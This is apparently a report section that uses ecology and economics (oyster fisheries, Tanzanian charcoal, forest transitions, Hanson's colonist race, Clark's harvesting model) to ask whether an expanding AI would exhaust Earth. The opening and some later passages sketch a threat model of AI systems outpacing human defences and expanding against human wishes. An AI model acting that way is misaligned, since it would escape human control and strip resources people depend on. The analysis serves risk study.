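Much depends on whether AI systems or human defences improve faster. If the systems' ability to get around the defences doubled every year, and the strength of the defences doubled every two years, the systems would gain a 32-fold advantage in ten years. If both doubled at the same rate, neither side would gain. Human defences would protect other species only as far as people chose to include them.

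Defences are most useful before an AI can run mines, factories and power plants without human help, because until then people can still refuse to supply it. An AI expanding against human wishes would already have overcome or avoided many of those defences. Earth would then be much like a newly invaded region, except that some people would have expected the expansion.

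## Do human frontiers exhaust or relieve the region they start from?

Unlike toads in Queensland, people on a frontier send grain, timber and fish back to the region they came from. In nineteenth-century New England, as cheaper grain arrived from further west, farmers abandoned their fields and trees grew over them. But the region's oyster grounds did not recover, even though crews moved on to fresh beds in Chesapeake Bay.

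### Oysters near the cities

Wild oysters grow in sheltered estuaries, which are also good places to build ports. In 2004 Michael Kirby traced the history of oyster fishing along the east and west coasts of North America and the east coast of Australia. Fisheries near growing cities collapsed first, and the collapses then spread along the coasts.

In Chesapeake Bay, settlers did only limited, local damage to the oyster reefs in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Large-scale commercial fishing began in the early 1800s, when New England crews who had depleted their own beds arrived with dredges. By 1851, San Francisco was getting oysters from Shoalwater Bay, nearly 1,000 kilometres to the north. HistoryLink's *Shoalwater Bay oysters begin feeding San Francisco in 1851* reports that the trade flourished until the 1880s.

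Kirby measured distance by position along the coast, estuary by estuary, and took the dates from the history of the fisheries. Catches are an imperfect guide to how many oysters remain, because they also depend on prices and on how many boats go out. *Historical ecology with real numbers* estimated the area and weight of the oyster grounds. At the north-eastern end of the coast between Cape Cod and Cape Hatteras, two-thirds of both had disappeared since the late 1800s. For United States estuaries as a whole, *The effects of Mid-Holocene foragers on the European oyster in Denmark* cites a 64 percent loss of area and an 88 percent loss of weight for the eastern oyster, so a surviving hectare holds about a third as much oyster as it used to.

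Oysters breed prolifically, but they may not return after the dredgers leave, because young oysters settle on the shells of older ones and dredging removes the shells. Virginians used the shells to build roads, make lime and bed railway tracks. Although oysters are renewable, the reef they need is closer to a fixed stock. Dredging therefore lowered both the oyster population (n in the logistic equation) and the number of oysters the reef could support (K).

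### Logging and charcoal around Dar es Salaam

The nineteenth-century economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen explained why people might use up what is nearest to a city first. Goods have to pay for their own transport. If a kilogram of charcoal sells in the city for p, costs h to make and costs s to carry one kilometre, producing it is worthwhile up to a distance of

D = (p − h)/s

Loggers work further out than charcoal makers because a valuable log sells for enough to cover a longer trip. When the nearest forests run out, the price rises and D grows.

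Ahrends, Burgess and colleagues (2010), in *Predictable waves of sequential forest degradation and biodiversity loss*, tested this idea in forests 10 to 220 kilometres from Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city. They compared surveys from around 1991 and 2005, recording about 12,000 trees and stumps in the second. They measured distance with a car's odometer, so their figures are road distances, which are longer than straight-line distances.

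| Main use of the forest | Distance from the city, 1991 | Distance from the city, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal | up to 20 km | up to 50 km |
| Low- and medium-value timber | 20–50 km | 50–170 km |
| High-value timber | beyond 50 km | beyond 210 km |

The inner edge of high-value logging moved from 50 to 170 kilometres, or about 9 kilometres a year. The zone where charcoal was the main use grew by about 2 kilometres a year. The most distant charcoal makers also moved from 50 to 170 kilometres, much faster than the zone grew, so the speed of the charcoal wave depends on which edge one measures.

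As von Thünen's reasoning predicts, the price of charcoal in the city rose from 18 to 27 US cents a kilogram between 1997 and 2007, after adjusting for inflation. If carrying a kilogram one kilometre cost a tenth of a cent, this rise alone would add 90 kilometres to D.

By 2005 the forests within 20 kilometres of the city had 25 trees per hectare. Forests 20 to 50 kilometres away had 99, and those at least 200 kilometres away had 193. The nearest forest had an estimated 8 to 13 tree species in a standard sample, compared with 41 to 52 in the farthest. Loggers had removed every tree of two of the most valuable species and nearly all of two others.

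The marginal value theorem suggests that a forager with better patches nearby will leave much of each patch uneaten. Around Dar es Salaam, however, loggers took the most valuable trees and moved outward, others came for the poorer timber, and charcoal makers burned what remained. A place is safe from an expander with many uses for it only when none of those uses is worthwhile any longer. *Charcoal production in the tropical woodlands of southern Mozambique* reports that charcoal makers there have likewise turned to less suitable trees as the better ones run out.

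Ahrends and colleagues compared only ten forests in 2005, though they chose ones with similar climate, soils and terrain. Distance from the city explained 60 to 80 percent of the variation in most measures of damage. But distance was hard to separate from road access, because lorries could also reach the nearer forests more easily.

*State and evolution of the African rainforests between 1990 and 2010* supports the pattern on a larger scale, using travel time to the nearest town of at least 50,000 people as the measure of distance. Between 2000 and 2010, deforestation was very high within five hours of a town and almost zero beyond twelve hours. Five hours is about the limit for a return trip in one day.

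Heavy use near cities can coexist with growth elsewhere. *Carbon losses from deforestation and widespread degradation offset by extensive growth* examined a large area of African woodland, including parts of Tanzania, Malawi and Mozambique, from 2007 to 2010. Tree mass increased in 48 percent of the wooded area, while people cleared 8 percent and thinned another 17 percent. The total carbon in the trees stayed about the same. But in parts of Tanzania that had already lost most of their woodland, people were clearing the last small patches. A regional average can therefore look stable while the areas people have used longest continue to decline.

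### Fleets that move on

Fishing fleets can leave a depleted place more easily than charcoal makers can. Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006), in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, warn that fleets can exhaust a stock before regulators respond. A "roving bandit" fleet has little reason to conserve a stock, because it will be fishing elsewhere by the time the stock could recover.

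After Japan's sea urchin fishery collapsed, demand for urchins led to booms and collapses elsewhere, including in Maine. The University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* lists sea cucumbers and young eels as other Maine fisheries that boomed and then collapsed.

The order in which urchin fisheries rose and fell shows that demand moved from place to place, but not how far fleets travelled. *Far from Home* measures the average distance to the fishing grounds for the 20 countries with the largest industrial catches. Since 1950 that distance has roughly doubled, while the catch per kilometre travelled has fallen to about a third. Most of the change came from a few countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Spain and China, and many other fleets still fish mainly near home.

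Longer voyages may be the result of depleted waters near home, as with the seabirds of Ascension Island, so they aren't evidence that those waters are recovering.

### Forests that came back

Forest covered most of Massachusetts when European settlers arrived. By the middle of the nineteenth century, farmers had reduced it to roughly 30 percent of the land. It now covers about 60 percent, and New England as a whole is about 80 percent forest.

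Canals and railways brought grain from the Midwest at prices that New England's stony hill farms could not match. Many farmers moved west or took jobs in mill towns. *Deforestation displaced* (Pendrill, Persson and colleagues, 2019) cites this history as a case where food and timber from other parts of the country helped a region's forests recover.

Geographers call a lasting change from shrinking to growing forests a forest transition. According to *Forest resources of nations in relation to human well-being*, this can happen when jobs in towns draw farmers off poor land, which then returns to forest, or when a shortage of wood leads governments and landowners to plant trees. The paper calls the sequence of decline and recovery universal. Meyfroidt (2024) disagrees, describing it as a pattern that depends on particular causes and is not inevitable. The evidence favours Meyfroidt, since most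 tropical countries had not reached the turning point when the first paper appeared. A country that has begun to regain forest could also lose it again.

Britain relied on land overseas to meet needs that its own land would otherwise have had to meet. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz called this land "ghost acres". He estimated that replacing the cotton Britain imported in 1830 with wool would have required about 23 million extra acres of pasture, about two-fifths of the area of Great Britain. Enslaved people grew much of that cotton in the American South, on land taken from Native Americans. Coal also relieved British land by replacing firewood that would have needed millions more acres of woodland.

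Britain still used its countryside heavily despite the ghost acres. Overseas supplies also allowed more people to live in Britain, and the population rose from about 10 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901. Woodland covered only about 5 percent of the country in the early twentieth century. It has since grown to about 13 percent, partly because the government planted trees in response to a timber shortage during the First World War.

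### How much of the recovery moved the damage elsewhere?

If a country stops cutting its own trees and imports wood instead, it may just move the logging abroad. In 2010 Patrick Meyfroidt, Thomas Rudel and Eric Lambin examined seven developing countries where forests had begun to expand. For every 100 hectares of forest these countries gained, their additional wood imports required about 74 hectares abroad. But they also exported farm products, so some of their land supplied people elsewhere. Counting both farming and forestry, they shifted a net 22 hectares of land use abroad for every 100 hectares of forest gained, and 52 in the last five years of the study period.

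Vietnam was one of the seven. Meyfroidt and Lambin studied it separately and estimated that the wood it obtained from abroad was equivalent to about 39 percent of its forest regrowth between 1987 and 2006. About half of the imported wood was illegal. They estimated that Vietnam's own logging restrictions caused 58 percent of this shift to logging abroad, and that growing consumption and exports caused the rest.

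These studies estimated how much land or wood a country used abroad, but this does not establish that forests disappeared as a result. The extra crops might have come from old farmland, and the extra wood from forests that regrew. Pendrill and colleagues therefore estimated deforestation itself. They worked in three steps:

- They used satellite data to find how much forest each tropical or subtropical country had lost.
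- They divided the loss among crops, pasture and tree plantations according to how much each had expanded. If soybeans accounted for half of the growth in cropland, they received half of the deforestation attributed to cropland.
- They followed the products through trade records. If a country exported 30 percent of its soybeans, 30 percent of the deforestation attributed to soybeans went with them.

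An estimated 26 percent of deforestation from 2005 to 2013 was attributable to demand from other countries. Countries where deforestation was slowing or forests were already growing accounted for 87 percent of that share. In countries with growing forests, imports that caused deforestation elsewhere offset about a third of the net forest gain.

That leaves about two-thirds of the gain, so these countries did more than move the damage elsewhere. The estimate of the damage elsewhere may be too low, because the method leaves out forest cleared for timber if no farm or plantation follows. The method also assumes that exported soybeans cause as much deforestation as soybeans eaten at home, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

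### Did living standards along the Amazon frontier rise and fall?

The people who live around forests and fisheries may fare differently from the forests and fisheries themselves. If clearing the forest brings a brief boom and then leaves people as poor as before, they have good reason to keep moving outward.

Rodrigues, Ewers and colleagues (2009), in *Boom-and-bust development patterns across the Amazon deforestation frontier*, reported such a pattern in Brazil. They sorted 286 municipalities into seven groups by how much forest each had lost by 2000 and how fast it had been losing it. They then compared the groups on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The index was low where most of the forest still stood, high where clearing was under way and low again where most of the forest had gone. The researchers suggested that people had exhausted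 the resources behind the boom while the population kept growing.

This method uses the heavily cleared municipalities to represent the future of the forested ones, which is valid only if all of them are following the same path.

Weinhold, Reis and Molina Vale (2015), in *Boom-bust patterns in the Brazilian Amazon*, argue that the apparent rise and fall came from arranging different regions in a sequence, and that no single place had gone through it. Most of the poor, heavily cleared municipalities were in or near the state of Maranhão, which had been poor for a long time and had not had a boom. The average municipality there had a higher rural poverty rate than 73 percent of municipalities in the Brazilian Amazon in 1980, and 68 percent in 2000. The poor, heavily forested municipalities were mostly in the far west of the state of Amazonas.

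Weinhold and colleagues instead followed the same places from 1991 to 2010. The table groups them by their stage in 2000. The share cleared in 1991 is an estimate based partly on state totals.

| Stage in 2000 | Share cleared, 1991 | Share cleared, 2010 | Index, 1991 | Index, 2000 | Index, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly forested | 1.5% | 2.7% | 0.293 | 0.398 | 0.558 |
| Being cleared | 13.9% | 30.6% | 0.339 | 0.469 | 0.630 |
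| Mostly cleared | 46.5% | 74.5% | 0.322 | 0.461 | 0.623 |

The index rose in every group, and the mostly cleared group kept pace with the others. Rodrigues and colleagues were describing progress relative to the national average, so a rise in the index alone does not refute them. But income per person in the mostly cleared municipalities grew by 34.7 percent from 2000 to 2007, compared with 33.7 percent in the Brazilian Amazon and 23.9 percent in Brazil as a whole. If these municipalities were in a bust, they should have been falling behind.

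Weinhold and colleagues also fitted an equation to the records of each place:

H = b₁F + b₂F² + (place effect) + (year effect)

Here H is the index and F is the share of land cleared. The place effect captures what stays the same about a place, such as Maranhão's history of poverty. The year effect captures changes that all places share, such as a national economic boom. H would rise and then fall only if b₂ were negative, because the squared term would then pull H down once F was large. For the whole sample b₂ was positive, and when estimated separately for each stage of clearing, it did not differ significantly from zero.

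Studies of individual settlements suggest the same. In Ouro Preto, household incomes grew and then levelled off over four rounds of surveys between 1996 and 2009. Ouro Preto has unusually good soil, but households in Machadinho, where the soil is poor, more than tripled their real spending between 1999 and 2008. Jill Caviglia-Harris, who had also studied Ouro Preto, disputed the bust with colleagues in 2016.

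Following the same places over time is the better way to test a claim about change, and on that evidence the bust probably did not happen between 1991 and 2010, though it could still come later. Progress during those years does not show that the land stayed productive, because it may have depended on government spending or on jobs unrelated to the land. Weinhold and colleagues do not claim that clearing the forest made people better off.

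Both sides agree that the forest disappeared. In the municipalities that were mostly cleared by 2000, people became healthier, better educated and richer while the cleared share of the land rose from about half to three-quarters. By this report's definition, the frontier spared its human residents but consumed the habitat of many forest animals.

### What allows a home region to recover?

Recovery first requires a resource that can regrow. Trees returned to New England's fields because the soil was still there and nearby woods supplied seed. Oysters, by contrast, had lost much of the reef they needed. A mining region can recover its woods and rivers but not its ore.

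Cheaper supplies from elsewhere also help relieve the starting region. Midwestern grain made it unprofitable to farm much of New England. Dar es Salaam had no affordable replacement for charcoal, so people kept cutting trees near the city even as other woodcutters moved further out. Imported goods have to be cheaper after transport is included. Even rich asteroids would do little to relieve Earth's mines if bringing the metal back cost more than mining it here, although a factory in space could use the metal without that expense.

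Cheap imports are not enough to relieve the land if local people have no better option than to keep using it. Forests recovered in many countries when factories and offices offered better wages and farmers could no longer afford workers for their poorest fields. *Redefining “abandoned” agricultural land in the context of reforestation* warns that fields that seem abandoned may only be lying fallow. When conditions change, a farmer can clear the young trees and plant again. Higher wages elsewhere would protect land less from an industry that could build its own workers.

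Residents also need the power and the wish to protect the place. Indigenous peoples harvested oysters for thousands of years in eastern Australia and on both coasts of North America, according to *Indigenous oyster fisheries persisted for millennia and should inform future management*. The fisheries collapsed after colonial governments dispossessed these communities and commercial overfishing began. Long use therefore does not always exhaust a place. But these communities were not supplying distant cities, so their control over the oysters only partly explains why the fisheries lasted.

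Maine's lobster fishers have long organised themselves in local groups that guard their own fishing areas, and the state manages the fishery at a similar scale. The lobster fishery has lasted. Maine also gave urchin fishers a share in managing their fishery, but the urchin population collapsed anyway. A formal say in the rules may come too late or cover too large an area to stop a boom that is already under way.

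Tanzania shows how little a law can do without enforcement. The country required logging licences and banned the export of unprocessed logs, but in 2005 China recorded importing ten times as much timber from Tanzania as Tanzania declared exporting to all countries. Ahrends and colleagues found no link between how a forest was managed and how badly it was damaged. But Kisiju, the only forest in their 1991 survey without legal protection, was also the only one that people had cleared completely by 2005. One forest is weak evidence, but even poorly enforced protection may have saved the others from being completely cleared.

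Stronger control over a territory can keep an expanding population out. When coastal countries claimed the waters up to 200 nautical miles from their shores, mostly in the 1970s, the Japanese and Soviet fleets lost access to many distant grounds and began fishing closer to home. The coastal countries had coastguards and could keep ships out. People facing a powerful AI would need a similar way to deny it land, energy and materials.

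Even where all these conditions hold, recovery starts late and remains incomplete. A forest transition by definition begins after deforestation, and Massachusetts lost most of its forest first. The regrown forest is younger and has a different mix of species. Wolves have not re-established themselves, the passenger pigeon is extinct, and an imported fungus has killed almost all of the large chestnut trees. Many of Britain's new woods are plantations of Sitka spruce, a tree from North America. An animal species that needed the old forest would have had to survive elsewhere for a century or more before returning.

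## What makes a consumer hold back?

Maine's lobster fishers limit their catch because they have rules and can keep outsiders away. An expander without such rules might still show restraint, which means consuming less than it could when nothing outside forces it to. Restraint could evolve if populations that overuse their food die out. It could also come from foresight, if a consumer can work out that taking less now will bring it more later.

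### Why heavy feeders usually win

A prudent predator catches enough prey to sustain its population, but not so much that it runs out of food. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022), in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, trace the idea to the ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin. He noticed that food passes from prey to predators in the wild about as efficiently as it does under the best artificial harvesting in a laboratory, and suggested that predators had evolved to manage their prey well.

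An individual that takes more usually leaves more offspring, even if the population suffers. In the earlier consumer–resource example, light feeders, with a feeding rate of 0.004, hold a regrowing resource at 50 units, and the place supports 62.5 of them. If a heavy feeder with a rate of 0.01 appears, its descendants at first increase by 15 percent a year, while the light feeders only replace themselves. As the heavy feeders multiply, the food falls to 20 units. At that level the light feeders decline by 6 percent a year and die out, and the place supports 40 consumers instead of 62.5.

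The heavy feeders win at any level of food. If the two feeding rates are a₁ and a₂, growth per head differs by

e(a₂ − a₁)R

which is positive as long as any food remains.

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin objected that prudence would need group selection, in which whole groups survive or die out because of how their members behave. They thought this was unlikely to happen. For restraint to spread, the food that one individual leaves must go mainly to others that also hold back. If restraint costs an individual C offspring and gives its neighbours B extra offspring in total, it spreads when

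FB > C

where F measures how much more likely than average those neighbours are to share the trait. If an individual gives up one offspring and its neighbours gain three, F must be more than a third. Half-siblings have an F of a quarter, so even a group of half-siblings would not be closely related enough. In a population that mixes freely, F is close to zero.

### Beetles selected for small groups

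In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade imposed strong group selection on flour beetles in the laboratory. He kept them in separate groups and repeatedly chose either the largest or the smallest groups to start the next ones. After nine rounds, the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

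The small groups of beetles stayed small partly because adults ate eggs and larvae, as cane toad tadpoles do in Australia. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this result to warn against expecting nature to find the solutions that people like. Biologists who imagined foxes having fewer cubs to save the rabbits had overlooked that foxes could also keep their numbers down by eating one another's cubs.

Group selection had a large effect in the experiment, producing a ninefold difference in group size. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* reports that Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments on group selection and concluded that it had been effective in every one. But Wade selected for the number of beetles, not for the amount of flour they left, and cannibalism was one way to keep the number low. Anyone who tried to breed restraint into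 machines by counting their factories could make the same mistake, because a few large factories can use as much ore as many small ones.

### Viruses that run out of hosts

Restraint can evolve when consumers cannot easily escape the damage they do. In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew *E. coli* and a virus that kills it in plates of small wells, and a robot regularly moved drops of liquid between the wells. Strains of the virus that quickly used up their hosts took over when the virus could reach any well, but more restrained strains did better when it could reach only neighbouring wells.

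A virus that has killed all the bacteria in its well must reach fresh ones before repeated dilution removes it. If it can only move to neighboring wells, it will often reach one where its relatives have already killed the bacteria. *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* explains that viruses that kill more slowly also give the bacteria time to multiply, which eventually produces more viruses. Slow viruses lose this advantage when they share a well with fast ones, which use up the bacteria first.

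Bashey (2007) points out that the restrained viruses infected fewer hosts but did not exploit each host any less. The same was true in an experiment by Michael Boots and Michael Mealor, who limited the movement of moth caterpillars infected with a virus. This kind of restraint protects places that an expander has not reached, but not those it already occupies, such as the place where it began.

Restraint also tends to come late. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* describes epidemics of lambda, another bacterial virus, in well-mixed flasks. More virulent strains spread fastest at first, when uninfected bacteria were plentiful. Once infection was common, selection favoured strains that lie dormant inside their hosts. An expander with plenty of fresh territory within reach is in a similar position to a virus at the start of an epidemic.

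### Predators with several kinds of prey

Kerr's viruses had only one host, so a virus that destroyed it had nothing else to live on. Most predators eat several species, so they can survive after wiping out the best one. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg argue that prudence can evolve in these predators too.

In one simulation, new species kept entering a place from similar places elsewhere. Each new consumer inherited its general feeding rate, with a random change, from a consumer like those already there. The simulation began with 10 consumer species and 20 prey species and settled at about 147 and 260. Feeding rates evolved to the same moderate level even when the starting rates differed by a factor of 100.

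Moderate feeders do well in this model because aggressive ones lose their early advantage:

1. An aggressive newcomer multiplies quickly and drives its best prey to local extinction.
2. It survives on other prey, which it is worse at catching.
3. It now has little margin for error, so a new competitor, a disease or some other change can eliminate it.

Consumers that feed moderately last longer in each place, so they have more time to send out colonists. The collapse can come years after the damage, which makes it easy to blame the collapse on whatever happened last.

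Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg found four invasions that fit at least part of this sequence.

| Invader | Growth and harm | Decline | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comb jelly in the Black Sea | Passed 1 kg per square metre in 1989, and anchovies declined sharply | Fell about fivefold in three years, and sharply again in 1999 | A predator of comb jellies arrived in 1997 |
| Lionfish in the Bahamas and Gulf of Mexico | Grew 71% a year on Bahamian reefs, and killed off native prey in some field experiments | Fell by up to 99% in four years on some Bahamian reefs, and by up to 79% in the northern Gulf | Skin disease in the Gulf, unknown in the Bahamas |
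| Signal crayfish in 44 Swedish lakes | Grew rapidly; in Finnish lakes the species has depleted its prey | 41% of populations collapsed, after 10.8 years on average | Temperature had a slight effect |
| Argentine ants at 150 sites in New Zealand | Formed dense colonies and displaced other ants | 40% of populations disappeared | Unknown |

At the invasion front, the ants eat mostly animal food, but the longer they have occupied a place, the lower in the food chain they feed. They end up feeding much lower than they usually do in their native range, which suggests that they have used up much of their prey.

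Some of these places recovered. Anchovy catches in the Black Sea returned to their previous level after comb jelly numbers first fell, and other ants came back where the Argentine ants had disappeared. But Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg chose these cases to illustrate their theory, and say that only a systematic review could show how common the pattern is. The invaders did not hold back. They took too much and declined, and over many generations such declines would favour more moderate feeders.

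The model's result also depends on its assumption that about 80 percent of mutations lower the feeding rate. Without this bias, the consumers would evolve to feed so fast that they all eventually died out. The assumption is reasonable for animals, because random changes to a working body usually make it worse. Engineers keep the changes that improve a machine and discard the rest, so a machine industry would not have this bias toward lower consumption.

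### How much would a prudent consumer leave?

A prudent consumer can still use a place heavily. The extent depends on the consumer's basic reproduction number, which is the average number of offspring an individual has in its lifetime when food is at its undisturbed level. In the earlier example with one food, this number is 100/R*. A consumer with a basic reproduction number of 2 leaves half the food, and one with 5 leaves a fifth.

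Fisheries data allow a rough estimate of how much food real animals leave. A stock that fishing has cut to 20 percent of its natural size typically still produces about 80 percent as many young as before. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg take the similarity of this figure across stocks as a sign of evolved prudence. Under their equations, the figure implies a basic reproduction number of 4.75, at which a consumer would leave 21 percent of a single food. The equation that fisheries scientists use more often gives 16, at which a consumer would leave 6 percent.

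In both Kerr's experiment and the food-web model, restraint evolves because consumers that take too much suffer from the damage before they can move on. An expander with fresh territory nearby can escape the damage by moving. Selection for restraint also needs many places, since it works by eliminating populations that have ruined their own. An expander that has lived in only one place has not been through this selection.

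### Cooperation at the front

Evolution can nevertheless favour cooperation at the front of an expansion. Cooperation resembles restraint in that individuals give something up and their neighbours benefit. Biologists often study it in baker's yeast, which cannot easily absorb table sugar. The yeast releases an enzyme that breaks the sugar down outside the cell, where neighbouring cells can eat it too. Cells known as defectors eat the broken-down sugar without making the enzyme.

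Korolev (2012), in *The fate of cooperation during range expansions*, modelled cooperators and defectors spreading together. The sparse population at the front can favour cooperators, and in some conditions they take over the front and leave the defectors behind. If cooperators grow well even when they are sparse, they advance at the familiar speed of 2√(rD), where r is their growth rate in nearly empty territory. Defectors then invade from behind at

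2√(sD)

where s is how much faster a few defectors grow than the cooperators around them. If r is 0.4 and s is 0.1, the cooperators move twice as fast as the defectors behind them.

In *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation* (2013), Datta, Korolev and colleagues found that cooperators in living yeast became more common at the front and could outrun an invading wave of defectors. In that type of experiment, cooperators might win only because defectors cannot settle new ground without them. But in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation* (2013), the defectors could spread alone, and expansion still favoured the cooperators.

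In other microbes, expansion can undermine cooperation. *The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, by Luo, Lu and colleagues, describes bacteria that cooperate to swarm across a surface. Cheaters invaded the cooperative population over repeated expansions, but not in well-mixed liquid, where most biologists would have expected cooperation to be weaker.

Even where expansion favours cooperators, the starting habitat gains little. Cooperators keep their advantage only at the moving edge, while defectors take over behind it, including where the expansion began. Cooperators also don't necessarily consume less, because yeast cells that share an enzyme can consume more sugar together than they could alone.

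### A race between colonists

Selection at a front could also affect expanders that plan ahead. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who spread between stars or other rich places, which he calls oases. A small "seed" lands at an oasis, builds an industry and launches more seeds. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it. If colonists vary in what they want and pass their preferences on, the front will eventually consist of those whose way of life spreads fastest.

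How long should such colonists stay at each oasis? Suppose that a colony can launch N(s) seeds after growing for s years, and that only a fraction e^(−bx) of them survive a journey of distance x. At the front, an average of one seed per colony survives to settle a new oasis. If more survived, some colonists could leave earlier or fly further and still maintain their numbers, and they would pull ahead. Setting N(s)e^(−bx) equal to 1 gives the distance that each generation can cover:

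x = ln N(s)/b

If seeds fly at speed v and take δ years to land and set up, the front advances at

x/(s + δ + x/v)

For a given flight speed, this is highest when ln N(s)/(s + δ) is highest. The colony should therefore launch its seeds when its current growth rate has fallen to the average growth rate over the time spent landing, setting up and growing. This is much like the rule for Charnov's forager, with growth in place of food.

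For example, suppose an oasis has enough usable resources to make 1,000 seeds, and a colony starts with enough for one and grows logistically at r = 1 per year. With a setup time of two years, the colony should leave after about six years, when it has used 29 percent of the resources. With a setup time of ten years, it should leave after a little more than seven years, when it has used 63 percent.

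The colonists in this example leave some resources behind, but not to protect the place. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a plainer account of the theory, Hanson (2008) expects them to ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left it. He compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Resources that support only slow growth could likewise survive the first wave.

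Later colonists may soon use up whatever the first wave leaves. Those who fall behind settle for poorer oases and stay longer at each one. If even a few stay permanently, they can develop what remains and send seeds to neighbouring oases that others have abandoned. Hanson thinks selection at the front would only weakly discourage staying, because a colony can devote a tiny share of its resources to this without losing much ground. Such weak selection would also allow some colonists to protect a place if they wanted to, but it gives them no reason to do so.

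The place where the expansion began is likely to be used especially heavily. Hanson concludes that colonists following the fastest strategy should not leave their original home in earnest until growth there starts to slow. In his model, growth slows as a colony uses up the best resources. The origin would therefore supply the expansion during its fastest growth.

Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving, that nobody controls the colonists and that the race continues for many generations. He gives these assumptions at least a 5 percent chance of describing at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants in a million years. They fit the start of an expansion worst, because selection has had no time to act and whoever starts it may control all the colonists. A strong central government could also make the colonists hold back, but only if it acted before they spread too far to stop.

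### When an owner would leave some behind

A single owner doesn't have to worry that someone else will take what it leaves. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that such an owner might still choose to destroy a renewable resource. He was interested in whaling, but the reasoning also applies to forests and fish.

Suppose that the owner can harvest at no cost and sell each unit for the same price at any time. A stock of size x grows logistically, by

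g(x) = rx(1 − x/K)

each year. Let d be the yearly return the owner could earn by investing elsewhere. If the owner harvests one more unit now and invests the proceeds, it earns d a year. If it leaves the unit to breed, yearly growth rises by

g′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K)

The owner should keep harvesting while d is larger and stop when the two are equal. Solving r(1 − 2x/K) = d gives the best stock to keep:

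x = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

If d is zero, the owner keeps the stock at half of K, where it grows by the largest amount each year. As d rises, the owner keeps less, and once d reaches r, the owner keeps nothing.

The table shows the owner's choice for an untouched stock of 100 units with r = 5 percent a year. The total value is the immediate harvest plus the sum that, invested at d, would yield the value of the yearly harvest forever.

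| Stock kept | Harvested at once | Yearly harvest | Total value, d = 2% | Total value, d = 10% | Total value, d = 69% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.25 | 112.5 | 62.5 | 51.8 |
| 30 | 70 | 1.05 | 122.5 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The owner does best by keeping 30 units if d is 2 percent, but by harvesting everything if d is 10 percent, even though the stock could have produced a harvest every year forever.

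The last column describes an industry that doubles every year and can turn the harvest into more equipment. Its d is ln 2, or about 69 percent. A stock would be worth keeping only if it grew faster than the industry, which some microbes can do but forests and whales cannot. For a stock with r = 5 percent, the owner would keep some of it only if the industry took more than about 14 years to double. Hanson puts the doubling time of the world economy since the Industrial Revolution at about 15 years. At that rate, the owner would keep roughly 4 percent of K. He also suggests that a future economy might double every two weeks, which would make d about 1,800 percent a year.

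In Clark's result, d can reflect the growth available elsewhere rather than impatience. An owner that cares as much about the distant future as about today will still liquidate the stock if the proceeds can grow faster elsewhere, because it will end up with more in the distant future. Hanson's fastest colonists are infinitely patient about investments that keep pace with their expansion, yet they still neglect the places they leave. A fast-growing expander that plans ahead can therefore use up a resource sooner than a short-sighted one would.

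The formula also gives the owner no reason to spare resources that do not breed. Ore has an r of zero, so the owner would leave it in the ground only when expecting the price to rise or the cost of mining to fall. Any sunlight the owner did not collect would be lost.

### What could make the owner keep more

Harvesting usually costs something, and the cost tends to rise as a stock becomes scarce. Suppose a unit sells for 10 and costs 200/x to catch when x units remain. At 20 units the cost equals the price, so the owner stops there however high d is. If the price doubles to 20, the owner continues down to 10 units. The remaining stock is safe only while it becomes no cheaper to catch and no more valuable. Rising charcoal prices around Dar es Salaam are an example of how that protection can weaken. An industry might also destroy a stock it has no use for, by building on its habitat or poisoning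 it.

An owner might also value the stock for itself. If each unit left alive is worth w a year to the owner, as a fraction of its price, the best stock becomes

x = (K/2)(1 − (d − w)/r)

If r is 5 percent and d is 10 percent, a w of 7 percent is enough to preserve 20 percent of K. If d is 69 percent instead, w would have to exceed 64 percent for the owner to keep anything. Clark's formula can't be used to predict whether an AI would value people or other living things that much, because that depends on the AI's goals.

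The return d may also fall later, when a fast-growing industry reaches von Hoerner's limit and runs short of new room. If d fell to 2 percent, the owner would again do best to keep 30 percent of a stock that grows at 5 percent. But an owner that foresaw the fall might still use up the stock before then. If equipment doubles every year, a unit harvested ten years before the slowdown becomes 1,024 units of equipment by the time growth slows. Leaving that unit unharvested would be better only if it later became worth more than a thousand times as much. One year before the slowdown, its value would only have to double, but the stock might already be gone.

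## How much do Earth's resources matter while expansion is still slow?

Extra equipment is most useful to an expander at the beginning, when it has the longest time to multiply. Nearly all equipment would be on Earth at that point. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, but it has all the steelworks, chip factories and rocket plants. Its share of sunlight therefore understates its value early on, when an expansion still depends on Earth's materials, energy, factories and launch capacity.

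### What Earth offers a young industry

A chip factory buys machines, chemicals and spare parts from thousands of other companies, and on Earth those companies already exist. Hot water moving through Earth's rock has concentrated many metals into ores, a process that rarely happened on the dry Moon. Earth also has oil, gas and coal, and the power stations to burn them.

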